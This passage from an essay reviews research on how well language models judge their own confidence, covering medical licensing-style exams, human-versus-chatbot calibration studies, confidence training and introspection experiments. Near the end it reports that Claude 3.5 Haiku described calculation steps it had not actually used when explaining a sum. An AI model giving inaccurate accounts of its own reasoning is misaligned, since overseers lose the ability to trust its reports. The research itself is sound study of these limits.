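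This is good evidence against the strongest reading of the *Nature Communications* title. GPT-4o had the information it needed to question its answer, and could use it, but did so only after the user raised the possibility of a mistake. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the user started the monitoring, which a patient with no reason to suspect the answer won't do.

Hills reports two other examples, a list of gender-stereotyped word pairs and a summary of a psychological effect that left out the evidence against it. In all three, ChatGPT's first answer was flawed and its second began with a concession that it could be wrong. Hills didn't try the prompt on correct answers. If the concession appears every time, it doesn't indicate whether the first answer was wrong, and a user who acts on it will throw out good answers along with bad ones.

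The details of ChatGPT's reply are more informative than its concession. Its statement that the disorder is missing from the diagnostic manuals is specific and true, and ChatGPT would presumably not say the same about asthma. A fair test would include questions about 100 invented diseases and 100 real but rare ones, and measure how often the model calls each kind fictional and how often it abandons a right answer.

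Griot's group had already tested prompts that warned GPT-4o some questions might be unanswerable. With the warning, its unknown-answer recall rose from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%, as Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report. This result is better evidence of monitoring than Hills's follow-up, because the model still had to identify which questions were unanswerable.

### Newer models take the exam

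In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* reported results for two newer OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5. Each model gave an answer, a confidence figure and a judgement on whether it needed more information.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE (calibration error) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
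| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC2 (discrimination) | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown-answer recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1-nano's confidence implied about 80 right answers in 100, but it got 56. GPT-5.5's confidence implied 91, and it got 85.

AUROC2 matters to a doctor who has time to check only the doubtful answers. GPT-4.1-nano's score is little better than chance, so its confidence ratings would hardly help. Checking GPT-5.5's least confident answers first would catch many of its mistakes, but not all, because its wrong answers still had high confidence on average.

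Missing-answer recall measures how often a model rejects every listed option when the correct one is absent, as when a patient's real illness is not among those the doctor has suggested. GPT-5.5 did this about two times in three, and GPT-4.1-nano about one time in five. Unknown-answer recall measures how often a model says a question can't be answered when nobody could answer it from the information given. GPT-5.5 gave some other answer to 44% of these questions.

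Recall alone can make a model look better than it is, since one that always chose "I don't know" would score 100%. But GPT-5.5's overall accuracy implies that it answered about 91% of the answerable questions correctly, so it declined at most about 9% of them. The same arithmetic implies that about half of its roughly 207 errors were on the 277 questions with no correct ordinary option, which make up only a fifth of the exam.

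Four months later, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave the exam to GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. Its accuracy was 82.7% and its missing-answer recall was 73.9%, both close to GPT-5.5's. But its unknown-answer recall was 8.6%, far below even GPT-4.1-nano's.

The results probably differ because the prompts did, not because GPT-6 Sol knows less about its own limits than GPT-4.1-nano does. The May prompt asked whether more information was needed, which hinted that some questions might lack it. The September prompt asked only which option was correct and how probable each one was. Running the same model with both prompts would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

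On the 100 questions about the Glianorex, a fictional organ, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" 9 times and "None of the above" 28 times. The exam marks "None of the above" as wrong on these questions, but that answer is defensible because the organ doesn't exist. Counting both answers, GPT-6 Sol declined to pick a diagnosis or treatment-style answer on 37 questions, compared with 60 when its reasoning was switched off. In this single run, reasoning made the model slightly more accurate on the exam as a whole but more willing to answer questions about a fictional organ.

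The exam's questions and answers were online before the later models came out, which could have helped those models. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho say they can't exclude this. But GPT-6 Sol's training data extend to April 2026, more than a year after the paper appeared, and the model still scored 9 out of 100 on the Glianorex questions. A model that had memorised the answers would not score that. Publication may still have raised scores on the ordinary questions, which come from an older public test, or helped GPT-5.5. Researchers could check by inventing a new organ, as Hills invented a disease.

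Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), who include Griot, gave the exam to many more models as part of *Medmarks*, a collection of medical tests. They ran the collection on 61 models, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first. The ranking combines MetaMedQA with 18 other tests, mostly of medical knowledge and calculation, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model knows its limits. One side finding is more relevant. In 13 cases on a test of medical calculations, Gemini 3 Pro Preview received the correct result from a software tool and then submitted a different answer. This was rare in a test of 1,100 questions, but in those cases the model relied on its own answer when it should have used the tool's.

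### Where to set the cut-off

A hospital could accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. How well this works depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-6 Sol gave 93% of its MetaMedQA answers a probability of at least 0.9. Those answers included 180 of its 237 errors, so a hospital using 0.9 as the cut-off would accept about three-quarters of the model's mistakes.

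Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared it with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that writes no text but assigns probabilities to options the user supplies. Jev was less accurate, at 74.8%, but better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 against 0.146. Accepting only the answers that met a probability cut-off of 0.9 would let through only 48 of Jev's 346 errors.

Jev looks safer on these figures, but the cut-off also sends almost half of its answers to a doctor. When the researchers accepted only the most confident half or so of each model's answers, about 94% of the accepted answers were right for both models. GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores ranked its answers well enough that a hospital could fix much of the problem with a stricter cut-off, if it had local data to set one.

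Jev's design also limits it to the listed answers, which has led to the claim that it cannot hallucinate. On questions about the Glianorex, it chose one of the four ordinary options 52 times and "I don't know" 10 times.

The study also found that on two other medical tests, with reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than its token probabilities did. On questions about research abstracts, the AUROC2 was 0.786 for stated confidence and 0.560 for token probabilities. This is surprising because token probabilities might seem more trustworthy than a number the model writes down. Hu and Frank found the opposite pattern with grammar in small models, so neither signal is reliably better.

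### When the evidence conflicts

Exam questions differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affect a model's confidence. To control for this, Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 short cases, all about whether an older patient's memory problems come from probable Alzheimer-type decline or from depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured each diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal tested each one with three versions of the prompt, for 135 trials.

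GPT-4.1-nano, the weaker model in the May run, was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a right answer, with a mean confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its AUROC2 was 0.876 here, compared with 0.582 on MetaMedQA.

Part of this contrast may be luck, because the 0.876 is based on only seven wrong answers. The tasks also differ. In Nazzal's cases the strength of the evidence is visible, and a model can lower its confidence when it reads fewer clues. In a licensing question, the uncertainty is often about whether the model has remembered a fact correctly, and the text gives no sign of that. Visible clues don't fully explain Nazzal's result, though, because Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence and still found confidence about five points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

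All seven errors were in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline, and five of them were in the nine trials where signs of depression conflicted with that evidence. The model was right in only four of those nine trials, but its mean confidence was 73%. Missing information lowered its confidence by about five points, while conflicting information had almost no effect. For a patient with early Alzheimer's and low mood, the model would tend to attribute the decline to depression and give little indication that it might be wrong.

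The same model did much better when asked directly whether it needed more information. It answered yes in all 27 trials where the evidence was too balanced to decide. On MetaMedQA, it chose "I don't know" for only a quarter of the unanswerable questions, where choosing it meant giving up the chance of a right answer. The cases are too different for a strict comparison, but a separate question about missing information looks like an easy safeguard. It isn't perfect, since the model answered this question correctly in 84% of trials overall.

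Some systems go further and fetch the information themselves. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system, which chooses its own questions and tests, beat physicians on hard simulated cases. This is evidence that the system can seek information well, because it has to work out what it still needs to know. Judging its confidence would require a different measurement, comparing how sure it was when right and when wrong.

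Nazzal also tried four other OpenAI models. GPT-5 had the best AUROC2, at 0.919, and GPT-5-nano the worst, at 0.644, below the older GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5.5 made no errors, which left its AUROC2 undefined, so the exam was too easy to test whether that model can spot its mistakes.

### Six models and 20 specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of medical confidence covered here, in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave six models 2,000 questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. As a benchmark, the last column below shows the ECE each model would have had if it had rated every answer 100.

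| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its confidence ratings were barely better calibrated than if it had rated every answer 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated. As with the invented Model A, this doesn't show that its ratings would help a doctor find its mistakes.

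Calibration also varied by specialty. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions on skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of this may be due to flaws in the questions, which come from MedMCQA, a large set of Indian medical exam questions. A physician who reviewed a sample for Warner and colleagues found several that make no sense. One question, about the right blade angle for a dental procedure, lists only "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its options. The honest response is "cannot answer", but the test doesn't include that option and gives credit for a lucky guess.

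### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can train models to estimate their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tested ten small open models on questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to estimate its chance of being right before answering. Without training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The trained estimates came from an added component that reads the model's internal state, so some of the gain may come from the change in method.

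On questions close to their training data, the trained models' confidence tracked accuracy. On questions further from that data, it mostly tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, so the models had not simply learned to detect their errors. For one model tested on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

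Consistency is a useful clue because a model that switches between options is often wrong. It doesn't help when a model reliably picks the same wrong option, and Yax and colleagues found that confidence was far too high on many such questions. Unfamiliar patients may pose a similar risk. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that when patients were unlike any in their training, models gave recommendations with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

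## How human confidence compares with a model's

The medical exams scored models against an answer key and did not compare them with people. Human confidence may not be a high standard. In the study by Nelson and a colleague, students told to study until they were sure of every item recalled only half the items. Researchers have since compared people and chatbots directly by giving both the same questions and asking how sure they were.

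### Five tasks for people and chatbots

The broadest comparison is *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, in which Cash and colleagues used five tasks between late 2023 and March 2025.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard |
| Predicting Oscar winners | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Naming 20 quick sketches | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
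| 22 trivia questions | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 30 questions about an unnamed university | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 |

Both the people and the models rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. In the last three tasks, they also gave an estimate after a short practice round, before starting the task itself. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between the estimated and actual number of right answers, averaged over people or over repeated runs of a model.

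The fifth task used facts that nobody could look up, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's.

| | Right, of 30 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Average gap before | Average gap after | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.58 |
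| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.54 |

Every group was overconfident, except that Sonnet's first estimate was slightly too low. Every model except ChatGPT was better calibrated than people, though Gemini and Haiku were only marginally better by the end.

The measure puts people at a disadvantage because they differ from one another more than runs of the same model do. In the football task, people on average expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%, but the average individual was off by almost 16 percentage points, since some guessed too high and others too low. So "better calibrated than people" means better calibrated than a typical person, not than the group's average estimate.

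Discrimination was poor for everyone in the fifth task, partly because each question had only two possible answers. People got 15.5 right, barely more than the 15 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing can't tell which guesses are right. Sonnet got 19 right, so it had some useful information, but its confidence didn't show which of its answers were correct.

The sketches were a better test of discrimination. People scored 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74, with no significant difference between people and either model. Out of 20 sketches, Gemini expected to name 10, correctly named only about one, and afterwards estimated that it had named 14. Yet its confidence tended to be higher on the few it got right, much like the invented Model B, whose ratings were far too high but in the right order. Gemini had only about 28 right answers across 600 guesses, so its score of 0.74 is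 imprecise.

Cash and colleagues also asked whether the second estimate was better than the first. Nobody received feedback during the main rounds, so any improvement had to come from the experience of answering. Gemini's estimates got worse in all three tasks and ChatGPT's in two. Sonnet's improved once and got worse once, while Haiku's improved both times. The researchers suggest that people notice how easily an answer comes to mind, a cue that models presumably lack. This may be right, but people clearly improved only on the sketches. Their improvement on the university questions wasn't statistically significant, and they didn't improve on the trivia.

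Across all five tasks, the models were better calibrated than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and worse in seven. They discriminated better in 10 of 28 comparisons and worse in four. The rest were ties. These results don't support a general claim that chatbots judge their own answers worse than people do.

### The folded X

Psychologists also look at how confidence changes as questions get easier. It should rise for right answers and, less obviously, fall for wrong ones.

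Suppose a question supplies evidence of strength d for the right answer, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes the total up or down. A person answers correctly if the total is above zero, and is more confident the further it is from zero. When d is 0, the average distance from zero is 0.80 for both right and wrong answers. When d is 2, it is 2.06 for right answers but only 0.37 for wrong ones, because noise rarely pushes the total far below zero. If average confidence is plotted against d, the lines for right and wrong answers start together and spread apart, which is why researchers call the pattern a folded X.

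*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* looked for this pattern in 87 people and 87 runs of GPT-4. Both groups answered 60 general knowledge questions about Japan. A third of the questions had two answer options, a third had four, and a third had none.

| | People's confidence when right / wrong | GPT-4's confidence when right / wrong | People's AUROC2 | GPT-4's AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
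| Two options | 78% / 57% | 96% / 91% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Four options | 77% / 51% | 96% / 99% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Open question | 74% / 36% | 96% / 85% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

People's confidence showed part of the folded X pattern. Their confidence in right answers generally rose as questions got easier. Their confidence in wrong answers was lower, but it went up again on the easiest questions. GPT-4 didn't show the pattern consistently, and its confidence followed difficulty less closely. Across the 60 questions, the correlation between average confidence and the share of right answers was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4.

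GPT-4 was nevertheless about as good as people at discrimination in two of the three formats. Its overall deficit comes from the four-option questions, where it was more confident when wrong. It got 88% of those 20 questions right, or between two and three errors per run, and its score barely changed between runs. A few questions that it reliably got wrong with 99% confidence could have produced the whole deficit, because all 87 runs used the same 20 questions.

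All the models in these two studies are now old. GPT-4 was already dated when the researchers ran it in December 2025, and the newest model in the five-task comparison is from early 2025. GPT-5.5's results on MetaMedQA suggest that later models can do better, although that exam had no human group.

### Could an outsider judge as well?

A model might get a decent AUROC2 just by noticing which questions look hard, which an outside observer could do without knowing anything about the model's internal state. In the sketch task, people's average confidence for each word correlated at 0.88 with ChatGPT's, so much of ChatGPT's confidence may have reflected how clear the drawings were. On the trivia, the correlation was only 0.17, but most of the models' ratings correlated with one another, so another model might be a better outside observer than a person.

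To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could ask models A and B the same thousand questions and record which ones each got right. They would then show each model equal samples of both records and have it predict both models' remaining results. If confidence reflects only apparent difficulty, A should predict B's mistakes about as well as its own. If the models have useful information about their own states, each model should predict its own results better than the other model does. The test has to run in both directions because one model may be better at judging difficulty. The most informative questions are those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

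Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 study that similarly found that models predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted another model's. Some researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own states. But predicting what one will answer is different from predicting whether the answer will be right, so the experiment on mistakes would still be worth running.

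### What models learn from predicting their accuracy

The training study by Yax and colleagues bears on the same question. They compared the trained models' estimates with accuracy, meaning the probability a model gave to the correct option, and with consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

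Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a first-person form of metacognition, because the model detects a property of its own state. Tracking accuracy is more like third-person metacognition, because the model learns which topics it does well on, as an outsider could from its record.

Only the first-person form transferred well. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency on new arithmetic questions, by 0.23 on average. Their confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on science or medicine questions, by 0.14. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. It persisted when the researchers read the signal from the middle of the network instead of the end, so it wasn't just a copy of the final output probabilities.

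These results are a problem for anyone who wants models to have reliable self-knowledge. The signal that transfers doesn't detect the model's consistent errors, and an outsider could learn the signal that would detect them. There is also some doubt about whose self-knowledge this is, because the training left the adapted networks unable to answer questions, so strictly speaking an altered copy was predicting the original.

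Luo and Jho (2026), in *Predictive metacognition*, report a more hopeful result. They trained two small models on 4,000 examples to answer and rate their confidence together, by minimising

L_total = L_LM + α × L_meta

L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, and α sets how much the confidence rating matters. For a confidence c and an outcome y, which is 1 if the whole response is right and 0 if it is wrong:

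L_meta = −[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)]

On average, a model minimises this second penalty by stating its true chance of being right. Brier scores fell by 11.6% for one model and 17.2% for the other, and the improvement also held on tasks unlike those in training.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. An overconfident model can improve its Brier score by lowering all its ratings, without getting better at finding its mistakes. Tracking how consistent its answers are could also produce gains on new tasks. To show that a model has learned to detect its errors more generally, researchers would need to test it on questions where it reliably picks the same wrong answer.

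### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may reflect commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice until after they had given their ratings.

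Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted two things: whether a model would later keep or withhold an answer, and whether the answer was right. On average, across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, confidence predicted the later choice better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

That gap alone proves little, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly even if they are only noisy estimates of whether its answers are correct. Kumaran therefore took the ratings of the four models without built-in reasoning and removed the part that token probabilities could explain. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the models' choices, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness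 was 0.49, no better than chance. The pattern also held after a further control for question difficulty.

This analysis assumes that token probabilities capture most of a model's evidence for its answer. That assumption is less sound for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text, but the basic gap still appeared in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and test.

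Kumaran also examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, in the open model Gemma 4. Immediately after the model answered, and before it was asked to choose, a simple classifier could predict its choice from the activations with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Before the model answered, the AUROC for predicting the choice was only 0.68, so an observer who saw just the question would miss much of the signal, though one who also saw the answer might do better.

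Changing Gemma 4's activations along a direction linked to low stated confidence made it withhold more answers. So its confidence is connected to its control over whether to answer, but only weakly to whether the answer is right. All eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so their choices were of some use. But a model's "I'm 95% sure" may mean something closer to "I'm ready to give this answer" than "this answer has a 95% chance of being right".

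### Reading and changing internal states

Confidence is only one thing a model might monitor. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues borrowed neurofeedback, in which people see a live score of their brain activity and try to change it. They chose a direction among a model's activations and labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to how strongly each one activated it. After seeing many labelled sentences, the model had to label a new one, or write one that would produce a given label.

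Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could do both to some extent, and improved with more examples. They did best when the direction had a clear meaning, in this case whether a sentence described moral or immoral behaviour, and worse when it accounted for little of the variation in their activations. Their reports were also much less accurate than the activations would have allowed, so Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

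The moral direction is the weakest evidence of self-monitoring, because a reader could work out the labels from the sentences. Directions without an obvious meaning are better evidence, but a second model given the same sentences and labels would still be a useful control, because the first model's "reports" about itself also describe the text.

Other experiments avoid this problem by inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices. The text contains no clue to the concept, so an outside reader couldn't detect it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models can sometimes identify the inserted concept, but that this kind of introspection depends heavily on context. The survey also reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, couldn't detect even the length of its own reasoning.

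Models can also give a false account of a correct calculation. Ji-An and colleagues recount how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through an internal mechanism for sums near 92. When asked how it had found the answer, it described steps it hadn't used. This fits Chater's view that introspective explanations are inferences made afterwards. In other cases, however, the same model described its steps correctly.

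### What counts as metacognition

Steyvers and Peters think the evidence looks contradictory partly because some researchers ask a model for its confidence, while others calculate it from token probabilities. The two wrote in 2025 that token probabilities were consistently better at discrimination, which means telling right answers from wrong ones. That no longer reliably holds, since stated confidence did better in four of the seven reasoning-model comparisons that Kumaran could make, and in some medical tests of GPT-6 Sol. Steyvers and Peters also found that larger models tended to have better calibration and discrimination, so studies of different models can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

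A useful confidence signal may be only a statistic about answers. A weather model's 70% chance of rain is useful, but few people would say that the model is reflecting on its own thinking. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* interprets GPT-4's ratings as a product of how its outputs are distributed. Cash and colleagues say chatbots may parrot the confidence people express in training text. According to Steyvers and Peters, human confidence is usually thought to involve a second-order representation, a separate assessment of the information behind a choice. An LLM may not form one unless prompted.

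Human confidence may rest on similar statistics, which is a problem for this argument. Steyvers and Peters describe a theory in which people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. Yax and colleagues cite a vision experiment in which people's confidence followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy. It is hard to see why using one's own consistency to judge confidence should count as metacognition in a person but not in a model.

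Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, argue that AI researchers use "metacognition" for too many things, including prompting methods, calibration, tool use and hopes for safer AI. Grossmann and Karimi also co-wrote the "wise machines" paper. In the new paper, monitoring is metacognitive only if the system can use the result to evaluate or control what it does next. A confidence score would qualify if the system used it to decide when to look something up, but not if a researcher only recorded it.

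This rule is sensible and keeps both halves of Nelson and Narens's scheme, monitoring and control. But Ji and colleagues also allow these to be spread across tools, users and organisations, which broadens the meaning of metacognition again. By that standard, ChatGPT and a user who asks "could you be wrong?" could together count as a metacognitive system, even if ChatGPT would never have questioned the answer on its own.

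Under this rule, Gemma 4 has a limited form of metacognition, because it has an internal state that forms mostly after it answers and affects whether it keeps the answer. This metacognition is not very good, because the state is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.
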